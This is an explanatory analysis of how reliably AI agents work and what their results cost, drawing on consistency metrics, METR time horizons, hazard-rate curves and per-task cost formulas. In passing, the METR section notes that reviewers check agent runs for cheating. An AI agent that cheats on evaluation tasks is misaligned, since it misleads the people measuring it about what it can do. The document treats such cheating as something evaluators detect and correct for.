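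The Brier score does not have to rise with accuracy. An agent that solved 16.7% of tasks and always said "17%" would score 0.86, better than any agent in the table. The scores rose with accuracy because weak agents were very overconfident, and high confidence is wrong less often when an agent solves more tasks. The same effect can raise calibration, so part of the reported improvement in calibration may come from accuracy rising toward the agents' stated confidence. This can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. One agent in the table has 80% accuracy but a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

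Without the Brier score, the average of consistency and robustness is 0.82 for the bottom agent and 0.88 for the top one. Robustness was already above 0.9, so it had little room to rise. The headline is therefore fair, but the overall score is poor evidence for it.

It is too negative about the consistency of the four most accurate agents. They score between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency, while ten of the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.73. The exception, the least accurate agent, scores 0.80 mostly by failing every time. An agent with 80% accuracy could score as low as B's 0.36, so the best agents are more like A than B.

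A business choosing an agent has little reason to use the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton measures but keeps them separate. It calls for setting a minimum score on each measure before testing starts, so that an agent that breaks the rules can't pass because of a high average.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Accuracy alone doesn't show how reliable an imperfect agent is. Two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do, and an agent that scores well on a benchmark can do much worse when users phrase their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make an agent reliable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. But they argue that today's agents are far from perfect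 accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests.

Very high accuracy does guarantee high consistency, even well below 100%. An agent with 99% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its errors are spread. But high accuracy on a clean test doesn't guarantee that the agent can handle unusual wording, and it doesn't limit the damage from the remaining 1%. A shop might accept a hundred wrong refunds of £20 but not a single error that refunds an entire day's orders.

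In *New Paper*, an article for a general audience about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unreliability stops mattering in high-stakes, unsupervised work when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a year would make 100 errors at the lower threshold and one at the higher. That standard may be right for a power station, but a shop that already tolerates its employees' mistakes could accept a lower one.

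They also concede that, if reliability kept rising at a constant rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. The finding also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view that AI will change the economy slowly. They guarded against bias by fixing their list of metrics before running the experiments, but results from other researchers would be stronger evidence.

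### Newer models are steady on some tasks and erratic on others

In late November 2026, the tracker still included no model released after May. Several other projects have run newer models repeatedly on the same tasks to measure consistency, but none measures all twelve metrics.

The largest of these tests, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 285 tasks at least once but only 70 every time, or 25% of those 285. The newer Claude Opus 5 solved 401 at least once and 241 every time, or 60% of those 401. This is the best evidence so far that consistency can improve substantially from one model to a later one. A very capable model can still be inconsistent, however. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the 507 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 18% every time.

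How reliably GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, works depends heavily on the task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested it on operating a computer, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) on auditing, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) on programming in unfamiliar code.

| Test | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Every run succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 87.2% | 84% | 88% |
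| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 23.4% | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 26.6% | 9 tasks | 47 tasks |

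Succeeding 20 times in a row is harder than succeeding five times in a row, so the tests are not directly comparable. But Astra behaved almost exactly like agent A when operating a computer and much more like agent B when auditing. The ranking of models also changes. In the programming test, Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can check several attempts, and Astra is better for someone who needs the first attempt to be right. In the auditing test, Claude is the better choice for both.

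Consistency also varied in other tests. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on one group of tasks and GLM-5.3-Flash on another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. A shop therefore can't assume that a model's published consistency score applies to refunds.

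### Other teams find different weak points

No one appears to have repeated the whole Princeton procedure independently. The closest attempt, *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), tested two agents, built on GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2, on programming, data and tool-calling tasks. It too found that agents chose much the same tools from run to run but used them in a different order.

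Raj and colleagues' results on robustness differ sharply from Princeton's. When they reworded the instructions, pass or fail results still agreed fairly well, with consistency between 0.75 and 0.90. Changes to the task's surroundings did far more harm. When they moved the description of a software bug from the instructions to an issue tracker that the agent had to consult, the Kimi-K2 agent's accuracy fell to about 25%. When they required the XML data format instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, because the agent kept producing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags.

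The agents Princeton tested coped easily with altered formats, but the changes were mostly renamed fields and rewritten dates. Their high robustness scores may therefore reflect the gentleness of the test more than the quality of the agents. The Princeton team warns that it did not try larger changes, such as a new version of a tool's interface. A shop about to replace its order system should test the agent on the new system, whatever the agent's published score.

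Agents may judge their own work so poorly because they base their confidence on how many tool errors they hit. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the Princeton measures to agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agents' stated confidence correlated with the number of tool errors during the run, but that number had no correlation with success. An agent can fix the errors it hits and succeed, or reach a wrong answer without hitting any. Princeton's confidence prompt may encourage agents to rely on errors, because it asks them to consider whether they met any.

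Reliability engineers would ask for more than any of these tests provide. They define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about an AI system needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence from the exact version in use. The paper would also measure whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, which matters a great deal for refunds. If the shop changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, the old evidence may no longer hold, so the shop has to retest whatever the change could affect.

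## Estimating how long a task an agent can be trusted with

An agent that almost never fails a five-minute job may fail most jobs that would take a person a week, and a reliability score averaged over both hides the difference. METR's time horizon, the best-known attempt to measure how long a task an agent can handle, is usually the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. But a shop that wants 99% of its refunds right needs to know the length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, which is much harder to estimate.

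### From timed people to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It uses tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR times skilled engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the task's length is 60 minutes, the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

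The agent then gets six runs at each task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the way they score those runs can change the result. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

> ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln T₅₀ − ln t)

T₅₀ is called the 50% horizon because when t equals T₅₀, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If T₅₀ is four hours and β is 1, the agent completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks.

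A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. If a refund agent handles a thousand requests overnight, the shop therefore needs to know its success rate on a single short task, perhaps five minutes long.

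A 50% success rate can be an average of tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates in round numbers. The table adds Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in spring 2026.

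| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more |

Mythos is the last model in this series. METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

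Estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two, which matters a great deal for a forecast:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, original tasks | 212 days | 23 months |
| Rate Newsroom America gives for the original chart | 4 months | 13 months |
| Models since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 12 months |
| Models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 10 months |

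The drop from 109 to 89 days came from METR (2026) changing the tasks and re-estimating only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, not from newer models. The estimates for individual models are also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

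The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with human time instead of assuming a straight line. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

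This easy stretch does not explain the faster growth since 2024. The best models crossed it between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon doubled about every six months on Lee's figures. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, on harder tasks, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was only five hours, the doubling time was still under five months.

### What the tasks leave out

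To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. The best models now fail very few, so METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours on the 2026 task set is unreliable. The critique *How to game the METR plot* found a similar shortage in the original set, which had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' scores. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a horizon considerably. The critique also points out that AI companies train their models heavily on the kinds of task in that range, such as cybersecurity exercises.

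Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, they seldom require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. A refund agent has to deal with a customer, and its mistakes cost money. The same tasks do show that newer models can finish much longer pieces of programming than older ones, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. But he is right that a 16-hour horizon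 in software is little evidence that an agent can do a 16-hour job in a shop.

### The 80% horizon is much shorter

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). tdo (2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for that model. The first three rows use the original tasks.

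| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 3 h 6 min | 0.19 or less |

METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. But between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes.

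Part of the explanation may be that METR reads the 80% horizon off the same logistic curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, rather than measuring it separately. As METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations, a model that gets better at very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes. A single model's 80% horizon is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

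### Three curves and three answers at 99%

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also matter much more, because if a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, an agent has to complete all the others to reach 99%.

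Estimating a 99% horizon now requires extrapolation, and the estimate depends on the assumed curve. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours (960 minutes).

**Constant hazard.** The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord's 2025 paper proposes that it stays the same throughout a task. One reason to expect this is that a long task may consist of many steps, each of which can ruin the result. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general:

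> p = 0.5^(t / T₅₀), so T₉₉ = T₅₀ × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5) = 0.0145 × T₅₀

That gives 960 × 0.0145, or about 14 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the constant hazard rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. Under this curve, the hazard stays constant if the shape parameter, k, is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Ord reports values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

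> p = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k), so T₉₉ = T₅₀ × 0.0145^(1/k)

With k = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.00086 and the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds. The horizon is this short because a falling hazard concentrates failures near the start of a task, so they affect short tasks too.

**Log-logistic.** This is METR's own curve, rearranged:

> p = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β), so T₉₉ = T₅₀ × (1/99)^(1/β)

With an illustrative slope of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.0032 and the 99% horizon is about 3 minutes.

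| Curve | Success on 8-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures per 1,000 five-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 4 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 63% | 2 h 25 min | 50 s | 29 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 64% | 2 h 50 min | 3 min | 15 |

The shop's 99% standard allows 10 failures in 1,000 refunds. If a refund takes an employee five minutes and is as easy for the agent as a five-minute software task, the agent meets that standard only on the first of the three curves.

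The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, 0.15 under the Weibull curve and 0.18 under the log-logistic curve. METR's four ratios range from 0.09 to 0.25, all below 0.32, which counts against a single constant hazard for all tasks. The range includes both 0.15 and 0.18, so the ratios don't show which of the other two curves fits better. They wouldn't be a fair test anyway, because METR used a log-logistic curve to produce them.

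The Weibull and log-logistic curves predict success rates less than one percentage point apart on eight-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ almost fourfold. Ord puts the difference at twentyfold, but that requires a steeper log-logistic curve, with a slope of about 1.13. Other researchers have fitted slopes of about 0.6 to 1.0 to the leading models on METR's revised tasks. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, that range of slopes alone puts the 99% horizon between half a minute and ten minutes. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

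The choice of curve also affects forecasts. If all horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon reaches 16 hours in about two years with a constant hazard, nearly three years with the log-logistic curve, and about three years and five months with the Weibull.

### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

Hamilton's result suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because each point on it comes from different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

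Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and difficult tasks, and has a constant hazard on every task. Its half-life is 100 hours of human time on the easy tasks and one hour on the difficult ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on difficult tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 97% | 6% | 52% |
| 8 hours | 95% | 0.4% | 47% |

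If every task had the same constant hazard, 75% success at one hour would mean about 10% at eight hours. The average there across the easy and difficult tasks is 47%. The agent only appears to become steadier as it works, because by four hours it fails almost all the difficult tasks and nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant or even rising hazards.

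Repeated runs of the same task can help. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, Z, and a run succeeds with probability exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), where s is a scale and k is the shape of the hazard within the task. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this:

> exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t / s)^k)

So two runs of a task of length t both succeed as often as one run of a task of length 2^(1/k) × t, which is 2t if the hazard is constant. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 62% of the time on average, which matches a single run of a two-hour task. If the matching length is shorter than 2t, the hazard rises during a task, and if it is longer, the hazard falls.

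Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs. None of the main analyses had a 95% interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five leading models on the original tasks, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the chance that two runs would both succeed was about the same as the chance that one run would succeed on a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long. All five intervals excluded a factor of 2, which suggests that the hazard rises.

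Zhao got this result by comparing pairs of runs that started at least an hour apart, since runs launched together might agree only because they hit the same server fault. On METR's revised tasks, only five leading models had enough of these pairs, and the result held for three of them. When Zhao used all pairs, the result held for nine of ten leading models, but it held for none of the ten when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

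The conclusion also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. It requires that runs of a task are independent, that the mix of easy and difficult tasks is the same at every length, that the curve over all tasks is log-logistic, and that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. Without the last assumption, the result may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Zhao reports many intervals without correcting for their number, and he says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting, though he checked the proofs and results. His claim that METR's curve does not show agents becoming safer the longer they work is well supported, but whether they become more dangerous is still open.

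The answer would change how a business uses an agent. If failures come mainly from certain difficult tasks, as with agent A, the business can give those tasks to a person. If the hazard rises over the course of every task, the business should divide long jobs into shorter ones and check the results after each one.

### Making the same task longer

A more direct test is to keep the task the same and add steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, giving models the plan and all the facts that a simple task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as runs got longer, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect of earlier errors.

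*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks. In one, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to discover each link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. A constant hazard that gave 67% at eight links would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 did better than that at four and worse at sixteen, which is the pattern a rising hazard would produce. But the numbers are noisy, and another model did better with sixteen links than with four.

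Mittal found that, across long runs of all kinds, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last. Earlier mistakes may explain some of that fall, since an agent that got one balance wrong would carry the error into later sums. Both studies cast doubt on the idea that the hazard falls over a run, at least for simple chains of steps. Neither shows how a leading model of late 2026 behaves on a long real task, where it can test its results and go back.

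### Horizons on real work are shorter

Companies have started to publish agents' success rates on in-house work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses this kind of data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He finds that estimates for the newest models, which extend METR's trend using a general index of AI capability, are 33 times the OpenAI horizon and 41 times the Google one.

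OpenAI's averages allow a rough check of Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. If the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, a log-logistic curve through the October success rates has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure. For March, the same method gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third. These results fit Naam's claim, but two points aren't enough to test the shape of a curve, and the 80% horizons are extrapolations because all four success rates are below 50%.

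Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's last measured 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, is about 12 times his figure for OpenAI, not 33 times. The two figures also use different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that rate, METR's 3 hours 6 minutes would shrink to 19 minutes. But ten times is the top of the range, and OpenAI's October agents were probably more capable than a model METR tested in the spring, so some of the gap is likely to be real.

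A task's length also explains only part of its difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

### How to get a firmer estimate

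To measure a 99% horizon, METR or another tester would have to time people on hundreds of tasks lasting from under a minute to about 15 minutes, the range where the three curves give different success rates. On a three-minute task, the example agent would succeed 97.8% of the time on the Weibull curve, 99% on the log-logistic curve and 99.8% with a constant hazard. Distinguishing the Weibull curve from the log-logistic curve would take several hundred independent tasks, all checked for bugs.

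Testers could learn whether the hazard rises by running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with each version forming the start of the next, as Zhao suggests. They could also plant an error partway through and see whether the agent recovers. Timing people who already know the project would make the results easier to compare with work inside a company.

A shop can test its refund agent directly, without a curve. If the agent gets 299 randomly chosen requests right in a row, the shop can be 95% confident that it handles at least 99% of such requests correctly. The test wouldn't measure how well the agent would do on a four-hour stock audit.

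## Working out what a completed task costs

An agent that can finish a job may still cost more than the employee who does it now. AI companies advertise prices in dollars per million tokens, but a shop also pays for failed runs and for the employee who checks the results. The cost per accepted task is the total spending on runs, retries and checking, divided by the number of results the shop accepts.

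### From tokens to the price of a run

Suppose the shop uses an agent to handle disputed refunds, which involves searching old emails, courier records and payments. The agent takes 50 steps per dispute. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the whole text so far, which grows steadily from 24,000 to 100,000 tokens. The average is 62,000, so the model processes 3.1 million tokens per dispute, although only 100,000 of them are new.

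Providers charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. In early October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, the bill is:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
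| New input | 100,000 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Cached input | 3,000,000 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Output | 20,000 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| Whole run | | | $2.00 |

Without caching, the same run would cost $12.80. Even with caching, the cost rises faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads everything at each step. If the dispute took 100 steps and the text kept growing at the same rate, the run would cost about $5.50 rather than a proportional $4. Using several agents adds each one's tokens to the bill.

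The largest part of a task's cost varies. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that cached input was the biggest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of its programming work. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output was only 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51.1% of the cost. A business using Kimi K3 this way would save little by shortening the input and much more by getting the agent to finish in fewer steps.

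### From a run to an accepted result

Say the $2 run succeeds 70% of the time, and an employee on $30 an hour spends 12 minutes checking each result, which costs $6. If the check is always right and every retry has a fresh 70% chance, the shop needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts per accepted result:

> Cost per accepted task = (cost of a run + cost of a check) / success rate = ($2 + $6) / 0.7 = $11.43

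| Change | Calculation | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|
| None | ($2 + $6) / 0.7 | $11.43 |
| The run price halves | ($1 + $6) / 0.7 | $10.00 |
| Success rises to 90% | ($2 + $6) / 0.9 | $8.89 |
| Runs become free | $6 / 0.7 | $8.57 |

If the employee could settle a dispute alone in 20 minutes, for $10, the agent would lose the shop money at first. Halving the price of a run would only let the shop break even, while raising the success rate to 90% would save it $1.11 per dispute. Making runs free would save only slightly more, because the shop would still pay for the checks.

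Price matters more than reliability when checking is cheap. Halving the price of a run lowers the cost of an accepted result more than raising the success rate from 70% to 90% does only if a run costs more than 80% as much as a check. With a $6 check, that is $4.80. A programmer whose tests run automatically pays almost nothing to check a result, so halving the run price halves the cost of an accepted result, while the higher success rate cuts it by only 22%.

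Longer tasks cost more because each run has more steps and fewer runs succeed. *Agent economics*, a rough model from February 2026, combines the two effects by assuming a constant hazard rate. A task as long as the agent's 50% horizon then needs two attempts on average, and a task three times as long needs eight. METR's data cast doubt on a constant hazard rate for all tasks, so the figure of eight may be wrong, but costs rise faster than task length whenever success falls as tasks get longer.

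### When retries and checks fall short

The formula underestimates the cost if the agent keeps failing on the same tasks. Suppose agents A and B now each settle 70% of disputes, but A always fails on the same ones while B fails at random. The shop allows three attempts and then pays an employee $10 to settle the dispute. On average, a dispute costs $11.39 with B and $15.80 with A, because A uses up all three attempts on every dispute it can't settle. If the shop hands the dispute to the employee after the first failure, the average cost is $11 with either agent.

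Real agents can be a lot like A. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions to be answered from scanned US Treasury records, with three attempts at each question. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 64.8% of attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every question, it would have answered about 96% of them correctly at least once, but the actual figure was 81.4%. In 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times.

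Checks can fail too. When Tambi and colleagues, who work for the company Veris AI, gave a language model the correct answers and had it grade the agents, it passed 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off. Suppose the shop's employee misses one wrong result in ten, and each costs the shop $50. The cost of a correct result is then:

> Cost per correct result = (run + check + failure rate × share missed × damage) / success rate = ($2 + $6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × $50) / 0.7 = $13.57

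Halving the run price lowers this to $12.14, and raising the success rate to 90% lowers it to $9.44. Missed errors therefore strengthen the case for improving reliability over cutting the run price.

Wrong results that pass the check also make the cost per accepted task look better than it is. With this careless check, the shop accepts 73% of results instead of 70%, so its cost per accepted task falls from $11.43 to $10.96. If the employee approved everything, the cost would fall to $8, but 30% of the accepted results would be wrong. A supplier that quotes a cost per accepted task should also report how many of the accepted results were wrong.

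### The cheapest agent depends on the check

The *TreasuryQA Bench* results give each agent's cost per attempt at list prices, excluding charges for the document reader. Dividing this by the success rate gives the cost per correct answer. The last column also includes $6 for checking each attempt.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Success | Cost per correct answer | With a $6 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
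| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.56 | 64.8% | $2.41 | $11.67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2.45 | 60.0% | $4.08 | $14.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.62 | 51.4% | $1.21 | $12.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.19 | 41.9% | $2.84 | $17.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.25 | 37.1% | $0.67 | $16.85 |
| Grok 4.7 | $3.55 | 18.1% | $19.61 | $52.76 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the cheapest of the ten agents if a check costs less than about $0.70. GPT-6.1 Sol is cheapest if a check costs between $0.70 and $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 is cheapest above that. With only 70 questions, the success rates are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the narrow gap between Opus and Sol at $6 a check could easily be due to chance. But the gap between Opus and DeepSeek is much larger, so a business that pays people to check results shouldn't choose the agent with the cheapest tokens.

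An agent's cost on one benchmark is a poor guide to its cost on another. Kimi K3 cost $2.55 per attempt on the Treasury questions. When Smékal ran the same model on five programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, a run typically cost about 12 cents at the lowest thinking effort and 56 cents at the highest.

### Runs of the same task vary in cost

Bai and colleagues had agents built on eight models each attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task by the same agent. On average, though, the most expensive of the four runs cost only about twice as much as the cheapest.

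Smékal found a similar spread. In his 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, about two thirds of the repeats of a typical task cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount for that task. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. This variation averages out for a shop that handles thousands of disputes, but it matters to a shop that pays for one large job.

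In the study by Bai and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the second cheapest, then levelled off as runs became more expensive. In the most expensive runs, agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

Agents also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all the models failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was about 2 million for Kimi-K2, an older model than K3, and less than half a million for GPT-5. An average over successful runs alone would therefore usually be too low, so the run price in the formula must be an average over all runs.

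The cost of a task is hard to predict. The agents' estimates of their own token use were consistently too low and correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best). Human estimates of difficulty didn't help much either, since 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

A cheap trial run gives a better estimate. Smékal combined one 11-cent run of a new task with results from four other tasks to predict what the new task would cost with other descriptions and levels of thinking effort. The typical error was 36%, and a business would have to budget 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. He tested the method on only five tasks and one model.

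When Smékal cut a full task specification down to a short account of what the user needed, the cost rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. The success rate did not measurably change.

### Why estimates of falling prices differ

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from what each study holds constant.

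Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The data end in early 2025 and don't include how many tokens each model uses. If a model costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, the user pays the same amount.

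Gundlach and colleagues (2025) instead measured the cost of running a benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, summarises their result as a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Both trends can hold because last year's best score gets cheaper to reach, while the new best score costs more than the old one did when it was new.

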